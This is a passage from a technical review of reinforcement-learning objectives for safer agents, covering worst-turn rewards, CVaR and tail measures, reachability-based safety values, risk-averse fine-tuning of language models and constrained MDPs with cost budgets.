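| Score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
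| Running minimum before the turn | none | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| New reward | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

The new rewards add up to 0.1, the lowest score. Each reward is the running minimum after the turn minus the running minimum before it, so the intermediate values cancel.

Nägele and colleagues prove that, as long as the state includes $h_t$, the expected sum of the new rewards equals the expected minimum of the old scores for every policy. The equality therefore holds throughout training, and the existing guarantees for standard algorithms still apply. The same construction works for the product, the mean and many other functions of the scores, although some may require the agent to remember every past score.

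The cancellation needs a discount factor of 1, which is the usual setting for language models. With $\gamma=0.9$, the rewards in the table would add up to about 0.28, because the drop on turn 4 would count for less.

Most of the new rewards are also zero, which can slow learning. Nägele and colleagues saw a slow start in a related setting, where an agent searched for the best solution over many hundreds of steps. They suspect that the untrained agent mostly made things worse and so received zero reward for nearly the whole trajectory. They suggest starting with shorter trajectories. Worst-turn reward has the same weakness, because after a very bad early turn, every later turn gets zero reward unless it is even worse.

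A language-model agent can usually read its own transcript, but the transcript doesn't include the judge's scores, so the agent can't see the running minimum $h_t$ directly. During training, a developer can supply $h_t$ to a network that estimates values. Once the agent is in use, there may be no judge, and the agent would have to infer from the transcript how bad its worst turn so far was.

### Why the memory matters

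Nägele and colleagues illustrate the need for this memory with a two-turn task. On the first turn, the agent has no choice and scores 1 or −1 with equal probability. On the second, it can choose a safe action, which always scores 0, or a gamble, which scores 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The aim is to maximize the expected minimum of the two scores.

After a first score of 1, the safe action gives a minimum score of 0. The gamble gives a minimum of 1 nine times out of ten and −2 otherwise, an average of 0.7, so the agent should gamble. After a first score of −1, the safe action leaves the minimum at −1. The gamble can't raise it and lowers it to −2 one time in ten, for an average of −1.1, so the agent should play safe. An agent that follows this plan has an expected minimum of −0.15. An agent that doesn't know its first score must act the same way in both cases, so its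 expected minimum is −0.2 if it always gambles and −0.5 if it never does.

A developer might not like the best policy, though. If no earlier turn has gone badly, the policy accepts a 10% chance of the worst outcome in the task, because the expected minimum is still an average over trajectories.

### The recursive minimum under randomness

Cui and Yu optimize the minimum without adding anything to the state. They keep Bellman's recursion and replace its sum with a minimum:

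$$v(s_t)=\min\big(r_t,\;\gamma\,v(s_{t+1})\big).$$

They prove that learning with this rule finds the best policy when the task is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The proof uses two properties of the minimum: changing the future value by some amount changes the minimum by at most that amount, and raising the future value never lowers the minimum.

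Under randomness the proof no longer applies, because $v(s_{t+1})$ is then an average over possible futures. For any fixed score $r$ and uncertain later minimum $X$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(r,X)]\;\le\;\min(r,\,\mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Averaging each turn's score across runs before taking the minimum can overstate the expected worst-turn score but never understate it, because the expectation of a minimum is at most the minimum of the expectations. Overstating the score is the wrong direction to err for a safety measure. Language-model agents routinely face randomness, since websites change, tools time out and users reply unpredictably.

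On the two-turn task, Nägele and colleagues report that Cui and Yu's method always plays safe and gets −0.5. Much of that loss has little to do with memory. The reported values match a calculation that sets the value after the final turn to zero, which reduces the gamble's payoff from 1 to 0. Tang and colleagues set that final value to infinity instead, so that it never affects the minimum. With that change, the recursion would value the gamble at 0.7, and the resulting policy would always gamble and get −0.2. The remaining gap of 0.05 to the best policy comes from the missing memory. The recursion would also estimate the value of always gambling at −0.15, which is too high, as the inequality predicts.

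Discounting also needs care. Cui and Yu multiply the future value by $\gamma$ before taking the minimum. This helps in CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and the only nonzero reward is −1 when the pole falls. With $\gamma=0.95$, a fall ten steps away counts as about −0.6, so the agent learns to postpone it. With positive scores, the same discount penalizes longer trajectories. A ten-turn trajectory that scores 0.7 on every turn would get about 0.44, and a longer one would get less even if every turn still scored 0.7.

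*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) gives a more general account of when such recursions work. It requires that the task's dynamics and the return break down into steps, and that the way of handling uncertainty is compatible with both. The expected minimum fails the last requirement because the expected value of $\min(r,X)$ depends on the whole distribution of $X$, not only its average.

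One way to repair this is to add the running minimum to the state. Another is to learn the full distribution of the later minimum, which Tang and colleagues recommend for expected aggregates but leave to future work. This method would combine the present score with each possible later minimum before taking the average. A developer can also change the objective and plan for the worst random event instead of the average one. The recursion is then exact, because the worst case of $\min(r,X)$ is the lower of $r$ and the worst case of $X$.

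Researchers had already faced the same problem with the maximum reward instead of the minimum. Maximizing the single best reward suits tasks such as drug discovery, where one excellent molecule is worth more than many mediocre ones. Quah and Quek adapted a standard learning algorithm to this goal in 2006. Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues arrived at the same algorithm in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and used it to generate molecules.

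In their small grid test, an ordinary agent took the bottom row and collected 27.5 in total. The maximum-reward agent accepted a penalty of 8 to reach the top row, where the largest single reward was 9, and it collected 26.8. The totals differ by less than 3%, but only the maximum-reward agent's route includes a very bad step. Such a step doesn't lower that agent's score, because the maximum counts only the best turn. Scoring by the minimum ignores good turns in the same way.

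As Cui and Yu point out, neither version is guaranteed to find the best policy in a random environment. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, removed that restriction for the maximum by adding memory to the state. Nägele and colleagues' method is equivalent for the maximum, but it also covers other functions and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. The extra generality doesn't seem to hurt performance much. On 30 small deterministic grids, where Cui and Yu's method has its guarantee, the running-minimum method trained as fast as theirs and ended slightly better on average.

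### What agents learn from a minimum

Scoring by the minimum works very well in network routing. On a small example network, Cui and Yu's method found the fastest possible route, with a rate of 5, while the same algorithm using a sum chose a longer route with a rate of 4. In tests on 1,000 simulated wireless networks, agents trained on the minimum built routes of 13 links on average, with a slowest link of 1.76 megabits per second, compared with 31 links and 0.21 megabits per second for agents trained on the sum.

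The gap is more than eightfold, but the sum was a weak baseline. Every link has a positive speed, so an agent rewarded for the sum of the speeds gets more reward by adding links, and extra links in a wireless network interfere with one another. A mean would have removed much of the incentive to add links, but Cui and Yu didn't test one.

The minimum and the sum gave closer results in Cui and Yu's two game experiments. On CartPole, the two agents learned at a similar pace. In the video game Breakout, where a player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, the agent trained on the minimum lost a point for each missed ball and earned nothing for bricks. It scored slightly below the agent trained on the sum. Cui and Yu think it probably learned to keep the ball in play but not to aim. Training an agent only to avoid its worst moment can make it competent, but doesn't reward it for improving beyond that.

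Nägele and colleagues ran a test closer to the safety question, using a simulated moon lander in gusty wind. The usual rewards for landing safely and saving fuel stayed in place, and one group of agents also paid a penalty for its highest speed during the descent:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t-c\,\max_t v_t\Big].$$

Here $v_t$ is the speed at step $t$ and $c$ sets the size of the penalty. The comparison group received a penalty of $c\,v_t^2$ at every step, which punishes high speeds more than low ones but is still summed over all steps. The researchers trained five agents with different random seeds for each of several values of $c$. The maximum-speed penalty consistently gave more of the original reward for a given peak speed.

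This is good evidence that a developer who cares about a peak should penalize it, but weaker evidence for worst-turn rewards in general. The researchers measured success by peak speed, which only one of the two groups trained on directly, and a power higher than the square would have tracked the peak more closely. The simulator also provided the exact speed. The better objective still summed the task rewards and used an extreme value only for the safety measure. Hu and colleagues' mixture of minimum and mean is a related compromise, while other methods limit the maximum cost instead of penalizing it.

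Optimizing the true objective doesn't always improve results outside training, either. In the same paper, some agents learned to invest in stock indices by maximizing the exact Sharpe ratio, the average gain divided by its standard deviation. They scored 13.3 in the training years, compared with 10.5 for agents trained on a common approximation. In later test years, the scores were 0.51 and 0.53, which is no real difference. The researchers attribute this to overfitting.

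Tang and colleagues compared several rules for scoring a trajectory, using the same rewards for each. In their wind-world task, an agent steers to a goal through shifting winds, and rewards are higher near the centre. Agents trained on the maximum sought out high rewards, while those trained on the minimum behaved more conservatively and consistently. This fits their moon-landing test, repeated with four random seeds, in which training on the minimum produced a cautious descent. But the wind-world agents chose their actions partly at random, and the training method averaged over that randomness before taking the minimum, so, strictly speaking, the experiment tested the minimum of the expected rewards.

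Training on the minimum reward worked badly in two other simulations. Hopper is a one-legged robot that earns a reward at each step for staying upright and moving forward, minus a penalty for the effort its joints use. This penalty was usually the reason for the lowest reward in a trajectory. To keep it small, the agent stopped using its joints and promptly fell over. Ant, a four-legged robot, became passive, stayed close to the ground and collapsed.

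The reward formula for these robots contains no separate penalty for falling. When rewards are summed, a fall still lowers the score, because it ends the trajectory and cuts off all later rewards. Scoring by the minimum reward removes this deterrent, since a trajectory that ends early has fewer chances to reach a new low. So the rule that made the lander careful also made the walking robots useless. For a language-model agent, the comparable mistake would be to give clumsy turns low scores without penalizing the agent for abandoning the task.

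### Safety as the worst future margin

Control engineers also use the minimum to find out whether a system can stay safe at all. In Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, an engineer defines a safety margin $g(s)$ that is negative in every failure state and zero or higher elsewhere. For a car near a cliff, the margin could be the distance to the edge. The value of a state is the lowest margin the car will ever reach from there, assuming the best possible driving and the worst possible disturbances, such as wind or ice. A car 5 metres from the edge that needs 8 metres to stop has a margin of 5 but a value of −3. The value turns negative before the car goes over the edge, while the current margin is still positive.

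Fisac and colleagues made this value easier to learn from experience in 2019 by adding a form of discounting. The version in Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, also allows for chance:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,g(s)+\gamma\,\min\Big\{g(s),\;\max_a\min_d\,\mathbb{E}\,[V(s')]\Big\},$$

where $a$ is the controller's action, $d$ is the disturbance and $s'$ is the next state. One can read $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the trajectory stops now, in which case only the present margin counts. A system whose margin never changes then has a value equal to that margin, however long it runs, so this form avoids the length bias of Cui and Yu's discount. It still averages over next states inside the minimum, however, so in a random environment the value can be too high.

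A safety value alone gives the agent no reason to do its job. Rao and colleagues therefore learn a joint value for task and safety together. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the joint value of an action is approximately

$$Q\approx\min\{\text{task reward now}+\text{joint value of the next state},\;\text{safety value}\}.$$

Task rewards add up as usual, but the safety value caps the total. If an action will lead to a failure later, its safety value is negative, and no amount of task reward can raise the joint value above the safety value. The agent learns the safety value of its own current behaviour at the same time, so nobody has to work out the safe states in advance.

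For tasks with a finite number of states, Rao and colleagues prove under technical assumptions that the method converges to the best performance possible without ever leaving the safe states. They also tested a neural-network version on 11 simulated control tasks, mostly walking and running robots, while an adversary disturbed the system. Each task had five training runs and 1,500 test trajectories. The average safety cost was zero to two decimal places on seven tasks, and the highest on any task was 0.03. Three methods that limit expected cost did worse, and one averaged a cost of 153 on one task, with large differences between runs.

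The closest competitor on safety was a separate filter that overrides a task-trained agent before it does something unsafe. The filter's cost was also zero to two decimal places on seven tasks, with a maximum of 0.35. The joint method earned more task reward than the filter on 10 of the 11 tasks, often about twice as much or more. So the main benefit of combining task and safety, at least compared with this filter, was higher task reward at a similar level of safety.

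The cap does bring back one of the difficulties with large penalties, because it compares task reward and safety margin on a single scale. If the margin is too small in those units, the cap interferes with perfectly safe behaviour. The convergence proof asks the developer to multiply the margin by at least

$$\frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest task reward per step and $\delta$ is the smallest safety value that any of the safe policies under consideration has in a safe state. With $\gamma=0.99$, a maximum reward of 1 and $\delta=0.1$, the factor is 1,010. Rao and colleagues warn that such large factors can make training unstable, and in practice they tune the factor by hand. The neural-network version also loses the strict guarantee.

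A bigger obstacle for language-model agents is that the method needs a margin, a smoothly varying measure of how close the system is to failure. It also assumes that the agent can observe the full state. For a walking robot, speed or torso angle can serve as the margin. A judge's turn score usually describes how bad a turn was, not how close the agent came to failure. For example, an agent may have ten excellent turn scores and still be one confirmation click away from deleting the wrong folder.

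## The case for tail measures between the average and the worst

Tail measures score the worst few percent of outcomes, so they fall between the average and the minimum. Their supporters argue that the average obscures rare disasters, while the minimum depends too much on flukes.

A limit on average cost can still allow much higher costs in the worst trajectories. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) gives a bound for this. If costs are never negative and average at most $\beta$, the worst share $\epsilon$ of trajectories can average as much as $\beta/\epsilon$. With an average limit of 25, the worst 5% could average 500.

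The worst possible trajectory is about equally bad for careful and reckless agents, because even a careful language-model agent has a tiny probability of taking almost any action. The worst trajectory a developer observes depends on luck and the number of attempts. An agent that fails once in a thousand jobs will probably complete every job in a test of 100, but will almost certainly fail at least once in a test of 10,000.

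CVaR at a 5% level, the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, gives each outcome in the tail 20 times the weight it has in the mean. One failure in a thousand jobs therefore affects the score more than it would under the mean, but doesn't determine the score by itself.

### Turns or trajectories

Most of the theory about CVaR concerns the worst trajectories of a policy, not the worst turns of one trajectory. A tail over turns is easier to optimize, because it is another way to calculate a return and the judge has all the scores once the attempt ends. Its main weakness is that if the tail is a fixed share of the turns, a long trajectory dilutes a lapse, much as it does with the mean. In trajectory A, the worst 20% of ten turns average 0.5. If the agent worked for 100 turns, with the same single lapse and 0.9 everywhere else, the worst 20% would be 20 turns with an average of 0.86. Averaging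 a fixed number of turns, such as the worst two, avoids this dilution.

A tail over trajectories is harder to optimize because training has to estimate from many attempts whether any one of them belongs to the tail.

### How CVaR works

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a method for investment portfolios that finds the quantile and optimizes CVaR at the same time. For a return $Z$, where higher is better, their formula becomes

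$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-Z)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a trial threshold, and $(\eta-Z)_+$ is the amount by which an outcome falls short of it, or zero if it doesn't. A small increase in the threshold raises the first term but also the shortfall of every outcome below the threshold. The two effects balance when a share $\alpha$ of outcomes lies below $\eta$, so the best threshold is the $\alpha$-quantile. Subtracting the shortfalls then leaves the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes.

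In the earlier example, policy P's worst turn scores 0.9 in nine trajectories out of ten and 0.1 in the tenth. At a 20% level, a threshold of 0.9 gives $0.9-5\times0.1\times0.8=0.5$. A threshold of 0.5 gives 0.3, and a threshold of 1 gives 0.1. The maximum is 0.5, which is the average worst-turn score over the worst 20% of trajectories.

CVaR equals the mean at a level of 100% and approaches the worst case as the level falls to zero. *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (2019) gives the same two limits for costs. Policy P has a CVaR of 0.82 at 100%, 0.7 at 40%, 0.5 at 20% and 0.1 at 10% or below. Policy Q, whose worst turn always scores 0.7, has a CVaR of 0.7 at every level. A developer would therefore choose Q at levels below 40% and P at levels above it. The right level depends on how much the developer cares about rare lapses.

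### Why not use a quantile?

A quantile, called value at risk (VaR) in finance, also has an adjustable level, but it does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. The 20% quantile for trajectory A, for example, did not reflect the severity of the bad turn. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) lists the ability to measure dangers beyond the quantile as one of CVaR's main advantages.

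Training on a quantile could make this worse. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) optimizes a quantile by solving a related problem, in which the agent minimizes its chance of missing a target for total reward. The agent's best action depends on how much reward it still needs. Once the target is out of reach, all actions are equally good by this measure, so the agent has no reason to limit further damage.

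CVaR is also a coherent risk measure, while a quantile is not. Coherence, which Artzner and colleagues defined in 1999, has four conditions:

- If one option never does worse than another, it isn't riskier.
- Adding a certain gain reduces the risk by exactly that gain.
- Doubling all the gains and losses doubles the risk.
- The risk of two things combined is at most the sum of their separate risks.

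Quantiles can violate the last condition. Suppose two agents work on the same job, and each independently deletes a file 4% of the time. Each agent's loss at the 5% quantile is zero, because it deletes a file in fewer than 5% of jobs. But at least one agent deletes a file in 7.8% of jobs, so the pair's loss at that quantile is one file. Someone who approved each agent by its quantile would miss the combined risk. At the same level, CVaR gives an expected loss of 0.8 files for each agent and about 1.03 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 1.6.

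### The best action depends on past rewards

For a fixed threshold $\eta$, maximizing the formula is the same as maximizing $\mathbb{E}[\min(R,\eta)]$, the expected return with returns above $\eta$ counted as $\eta$. Because of this cap, a CVaR-optimal agent has to keep track of its past rewards.

Suppose the return is capped at a threshold of 10, and the agent's last decision is whether to accept a coin flip that wins 4 or loses 3. If it has collected 2 so far, the bet raises its expected capped return from 2 to 2.5, so it should accept. If it has collected 10, winning adds nothing and the bet lowers the expected capped return to 8.5, so it should decline. If it has collected 20, the bet makes no difference. The right action therefore depends on the running total.

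Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, proved that extending the state turns the CVaR problem into an ordinary decision problem, and illustrated the effect of risk aversion with a repeated casino game. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) likewise adds the accumulated cost to the state. Adding this cost is similar to adding the running minimum for worst-turn reward, and has the same drawback that language-model agents can't see the judge's scores once the agents are in use.

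CVaR is also time-inconsistent, meaning a plan that is best at the start may no longer look best partway through. Under the original plan, an agent with a running total of 2 should accept the coin flip. But if it looked only at the worst 5% of what could still happen, it would see a loss of 3 and decline. The original plan may also make a safety team uncomfortable, because an agent that is well below the threshold after an early disaster takes no special care to avoid risk and only maximizes its expected reward.

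One way around this is dynamic CVaR, which applies CVaR again at every step to the value of the next step and doesn't need the running total. However, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) note in *Return Capping* that it is hard to interpret and can make agents too cautious or too optimistic. For example, applying a 5% level twice can mean looking at the worst 5% of the worst 5%, or one trajectory in 400.

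Another method keeps the original objective and splits it into steps with different risk levels. After a bad event, a larger share of the possible futures falls in the overall worst 5%, so the risk level for the remaining steps rises. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) analyzes a version in which the agent tracks this changing level instead of its running total.

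The approach can fail badly. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an example in which a well-known decomposition picks an action with an estimated CVaR of 100 and a true CVaR of 0. The estimate is too high because the best action in one state changes when the risk level there passes 50%. The calculation uses the best action for each level, but the agent can take only one. The paper also shows that the loss from choosing the wrong action has no upper limit.

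### Most attempts go to waste

Policy-gradient methods avoid these decompositions by working with whole trajectories. For $N$ attempts with returns $R_i$ and an estimated quantile $\hat q$, the standard CVaR gradient is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le\hat q}(R_i-\hat q)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

At a 5% level with 64 attempts, the quantile is the fourth-lowest return. The attempt that sets it has a weight of zero, so only the three attempts below it affect the update. All three have negative weights, so training directly discourages what the agent did in them but never directly encourages what it did in a good attempt.

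*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) estimates that methods that learn only from the worst fraction $\alpha$ of attempts need $1/\alpha$ times as many samples, or 20 times as many when $\alpha$ is 5%. The problem is worse in a GRPO group of eight attempts, where 5% is less than one attempt. A developer could pool attempts at different tasks, but the worst attempts might then just come from the hardest tasks.

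Even measuring the tail becomes harder as it shrinks. Keswani and colleagues estimate CVaR from a network that predicts quantiles. They prove that the error in this estimate is at most $\delta/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\delta$ is the typical error in the predicted quantiles and $\epsilon$ is the fraction of outcomes in the tail. This bound is about $4.5\delta$ for the worst 5% of outcomes and $10\delta$ for the worst 1%.

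### Blindness to success

Discarding the best attempts can stop learning. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and demonstrate it in a maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step subtracts one point, up to a total of 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where, 20% of the time, a guard takes an average of 32 points. This path has the best average return, but a longer path around the zone has the best CVaR at 5%.

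The standard CVaR method never learned the long path. At times the agent took it in up to half of its attempts, but those attempts were never in the worst 5%, so the method discarded them all. In most updates, the worst attempts reached neither the guard nor the target. They all scored −32, which was exactly the quantile, so the gradient was zero.

Greenberg and colleagues call a flat stretch at the bottom of the returns a tail barrier. If it covers a share $\beta$ of attempts and $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the chance of escaping within $n$ updates of $N$ attempts each is at most

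$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With a 25% barrier, a 5% level and 400 attempts per update, the chance of escape is below one in ten million even over a million updates. Larger batches make escape less likely because they estimate the quantile more accurately, which keeps the estimate on the flat stretch.

The remedy has two parts. Training starts with the mean and gradually lowers the risk level, which reaches its target after 80% of training, so good strategies influence the early updates. Meanwhile, a sampler learns which conditions produce bad outcomes and creates those conditions more often. Reweighting corrects for their increased frequency.

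In the maze, the agent needed both the gradual schedule and the sampler. It learned the short path with the schedule alone, and it still missed the long one with the sampler alone. In a driving simulation where the agent follows an erratic car that occasionally brakes hard, the full method reduced the CVaR cost at the 1% level by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR method did worse on CVaR than an agent trained on the mean.

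The sampler needs some control over the training conditions. Developers of language-model agents often have this control, because they can make simulated websites fail or display hostile instructions on demand. But the sampler can only vary conditions that someone has made adjustable.

### Capping good returns

Mead and colleagues keep every attempt but cap returns at $C$, so training maximizes $\mathbb{E}[\min(R,C)]$. They prove that this gives the same best policy as CVaR when $C$ equals the $\alpha$-quantile of returns under the best CVaR policy. Good attempts now affect training, because a capped return can still be above the baseline.

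The capped return can also be written as a sum of per-step rewards. If $R_t$ is the total reward up to step $t$, the new reward at step $t$ is $\min(R_t,C)-\min(R_{t-1},C)$. When these rewards are added, the intermediate values cancel, as they do when the minimum is rewritten as a sum.

The best policy's quantile is unknown during training, so the method moves the cap toward the current policy's quantile while keeping the cap above a minimum. Mead and colleagues tested this on a harder version of the guarded maze, in which every step costs a point. All six of the method's training runs found the safe path. None of the six runs with the standard CVaR gradient reached the target. Of six runs that combined CVaR with PPO, two found the safe path, one took the short path and three never reached the target.

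However, the choice of minimum matters a great deal. In theory it could be as high as the best policy's quantile, but in the mazes this led agents to settle on the short path. A much lower minimum worked better, probably because the agent then lost nothing by exploring longer routes. The low minimum didn't work reliably in a lunar-landing task, so it was set to the CVaR of an agent trained on the mean, which required 400,000 extra training steps. The method is promising and avoids the problem of discarded attempts, but the minimum can be hard to set.

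### Training language models on bad responses

Several teams have applied these ideas to language models. The experiments below all give each response a single score, so they test tail measures across responses, not across the turns of an agent's trajectory.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, adapted the gradual schedule from Greenberg and colleagues. They trained the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J to continue movie reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. Training started with all the responses in a batch and gradually narrowed to the lowest-scoring ones. In tuning tests, the final share was between 20% and 40%.

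The table shows GPT-2's average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts, over three training runs. Higher is better.

| Task | Trained on the mean | Trained on low-scoring responses |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Comments, Jigsaw data | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text, RealToxicityPrompts data | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The movie-review result varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. The toxicity results varied much less. Training on low scores also made the movie-review model slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews.

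Each batch mixed many prompts, so its lowest-scoring responses probably came mostly from difficult ones. The test also selected difficult prompts and averaged the responses to them. The model improved on those prompts, but the test did not measure whether rare, terrible responses to ordinary prompts became less common. Chaudhary and colleagues also report better performance across all prompts, so part of the benefit may come from extra practice on difficult ones.

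In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead define the tail separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. They train one model with an adjustable risk level. A small network, trained jointly with the model using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, predicts the threshold $\eta$ for each prompt and risk level.

Their main experiments use Pythia-70M, a very small model. The comparison is with separate models trained at fixed levels using Chaudhary and colleagues' method. The table gives CVaR at two test levels, and higher is better.

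| Training level | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Sentiment, worst 20% | Sentiment, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training on nearly all responses led to much worse results in the tail. For harmlessness, the model trained at 10% also did better on the worst 80%, so training at 10% had no visible downside there. For sentiment, the 10% model showed the expected trade-off, doing better in the tail but worse on the broader measure. But the sentiment scores had standard deviations of about 0.25 across five runs, so the 0.10 difference on the broader measure could be noise.

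The adjustable model did about as well as the best fixed model at both test levels, even though it had trained on neither. This result is based on scores from the same models that supplied the training rewards. When a separate language model compared responses, models trained specifically for each test level won 49% to 56% of comparisons with the adjustable one, which supports the finding that a single model can cover many levels.

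### Comparing whole cost distributions

A developer doesn't have to choose a single cutoff. Spectral risk measures are weighted averages of all the quantiles, with at least as much weight on worse outcomes as on better ones. The mean uses equal weights, while CVaR puts all the weight on the tail. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use such weights to compare a new model's costs with those of a reference model:

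$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_{\mathrm{new}}(q)\big)_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

$Q(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$, $w(q)$ is the weight on that quantile, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. The idea comes from first-order stochastic dominance, which here would mean that the new model's cost is no higher at any quantile. But the formula counts only improvements, so a model can meet the requirement even if its cost rises at some quantiles. The guarantee of lower risk holds in full only if cost doesn't rise at any quantile. Chittepu and colleagues report that these increases typically approach zero near the end of training.

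The experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on questions with separate ratings for helpfulness and harm, with three runs per method. The cost model classified 55% of the reference model's responses as safe. This share rose to 93% with Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost, 97% with CVaR weights, 92% with equal weights and 88% with a focus on a single quantile. The CVaR result was stable across runs, but the single-quantile result varied by about 10 points, so it is weak evidence against quantiles.

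The CVaR version had lower costs in the tail than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost and lower helpfulness scores from a reward model, which is the trade-off a tail objective is meant to produce.

The advantage was much less clear on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that none of the models had trained on. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. The win rate varied by almost 8 points between runs. A version whose weights rise exponentially toward the worst outcomes did better, winning 28.0% of comparisons and losing 19.9%.

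### Looking for rare failures

A tail objective can help only if failures appear during training. If a model fails once in 10,000 responses, fewer than 1% of batches of 64 will contain a failure. In every other batch, the worst 5% of responses will be merely poor.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this by training a second model to produce bad outputs that the main model might plausibly give. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the second model aims to sample in proportion to

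$$p_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $p_\theta$ is the main model's probability, $r$ is the reward and a larger $\beta$ puts more emphasis on low rewards. Training maximizes the main model's average reward as usual, but also directly lowers the probability of the bad outputs that the second model finds. This doesn't optimize CVaR, although the aim is similar.

In a small test with one prompt and two-token responses, the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a bad output. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. The new method continued to reduce it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

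They then trained a 135-million-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter model on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. The method improved the trade-off between average performance and the share of very bad responses, especially where that share was already low. It used half as many updates to the main model, which made up for the extra computation of sampling from two models. Measuring CVaR instead of the share of very bad responses led to similar conclusions.

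The benefit depends on the main model having nearly finished ordinary training. In settings where the model was still improving, ordinary methods with twice as many updates did better. A well-trained model may also fail so rarely that the second model has little to learn from. If the second model does learn well, it becomes good at producing harmful outputs, and the developer has to keep it from being stolen or misused.

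## The case for keeping safety out of the combined score

Averages, minimums and tail measures all reduce a trajectory to one number. If that number covers both safety and task success, a certain amount of success makes up for a violation. Supporters of separate safety limits object to any such trade-off, however much success it requires.

The baselines in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, for example, include safety in the combined score. Agents that care for simulated dementia patients can earn up to 20 points per conversation for progress, manner and the patient's final state, plus rewards for single turns. A safety violation subtracts 5 points. A conversation that earns 18 points but contains a violation therefore scores 13, more than a safe conversation that earns 12.

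### Budgets instead of prices

The standard alternative is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Each turn gets a reward $r_t$ for the task and a separate cost $c_t$ for harm, and training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d.$$

The developer chooses the budget $d$ and doesn't have to say how much reward a unit of harm is worth. Budgets are also easier to state. In *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which concerns models that read text and images, the operator sets two budgets of a few percent each, one for harmful requests that the model helps with and one for legitimate requests that it refuses. The second budget is necessary because a model could meet the first by refusing everything.

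Many methods enforce the budget with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, give the usual form:

$$\max_\theta\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;J(\theta)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta)-d\big),$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward and $J_C$ the expected total cost. At any moment, $\lambda$ works like an ordinary penalty per unit of cost. But it rises while the average cost exceeds the budget and falls, to zero at the lowest, while there is budget to spare. So there is still a price, but training adjusts it until the agent keeps to the budget. *SafeDojo* (2026), which covers models that control robots, makes the case against a fixed weight: training can go on favouring high-reward trajectories that exceed the acceptable cost.

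But the agent gains nothing from being safer than the budget requires. If causing some harm makes the task easier, the best policy will usually cause as much harm as the budget allows.

### What a budget on the total allows

Suppose a job takes ten turns and has a total budget of 1. Ten turns that use 0.1 each exhaust it, and so does a single turn that uses 1. A limit of 0.1 per turn allows the first case but forbids the second.

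Many real constraints apply at every step. In an example from the survey by Zhao, He and colleagues, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. Careful handling beforehand doesn't make up for dropping the glass.

A limit on each turn's harm score also limits the total, since ten turns at no more than 0.1 each can't total more than 1. But the maximum total grows with the length of the job, and 1,000 turns could total 100 without breaking the per-turn limit. For harm that adds up, such as customer records leaked one email at a time, a developer needs a limit on the total as well. If harm scores can't be negative, a limit of zero on every turn is equivalent to a limit of zero on the total.

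### Limiting the maximum cost

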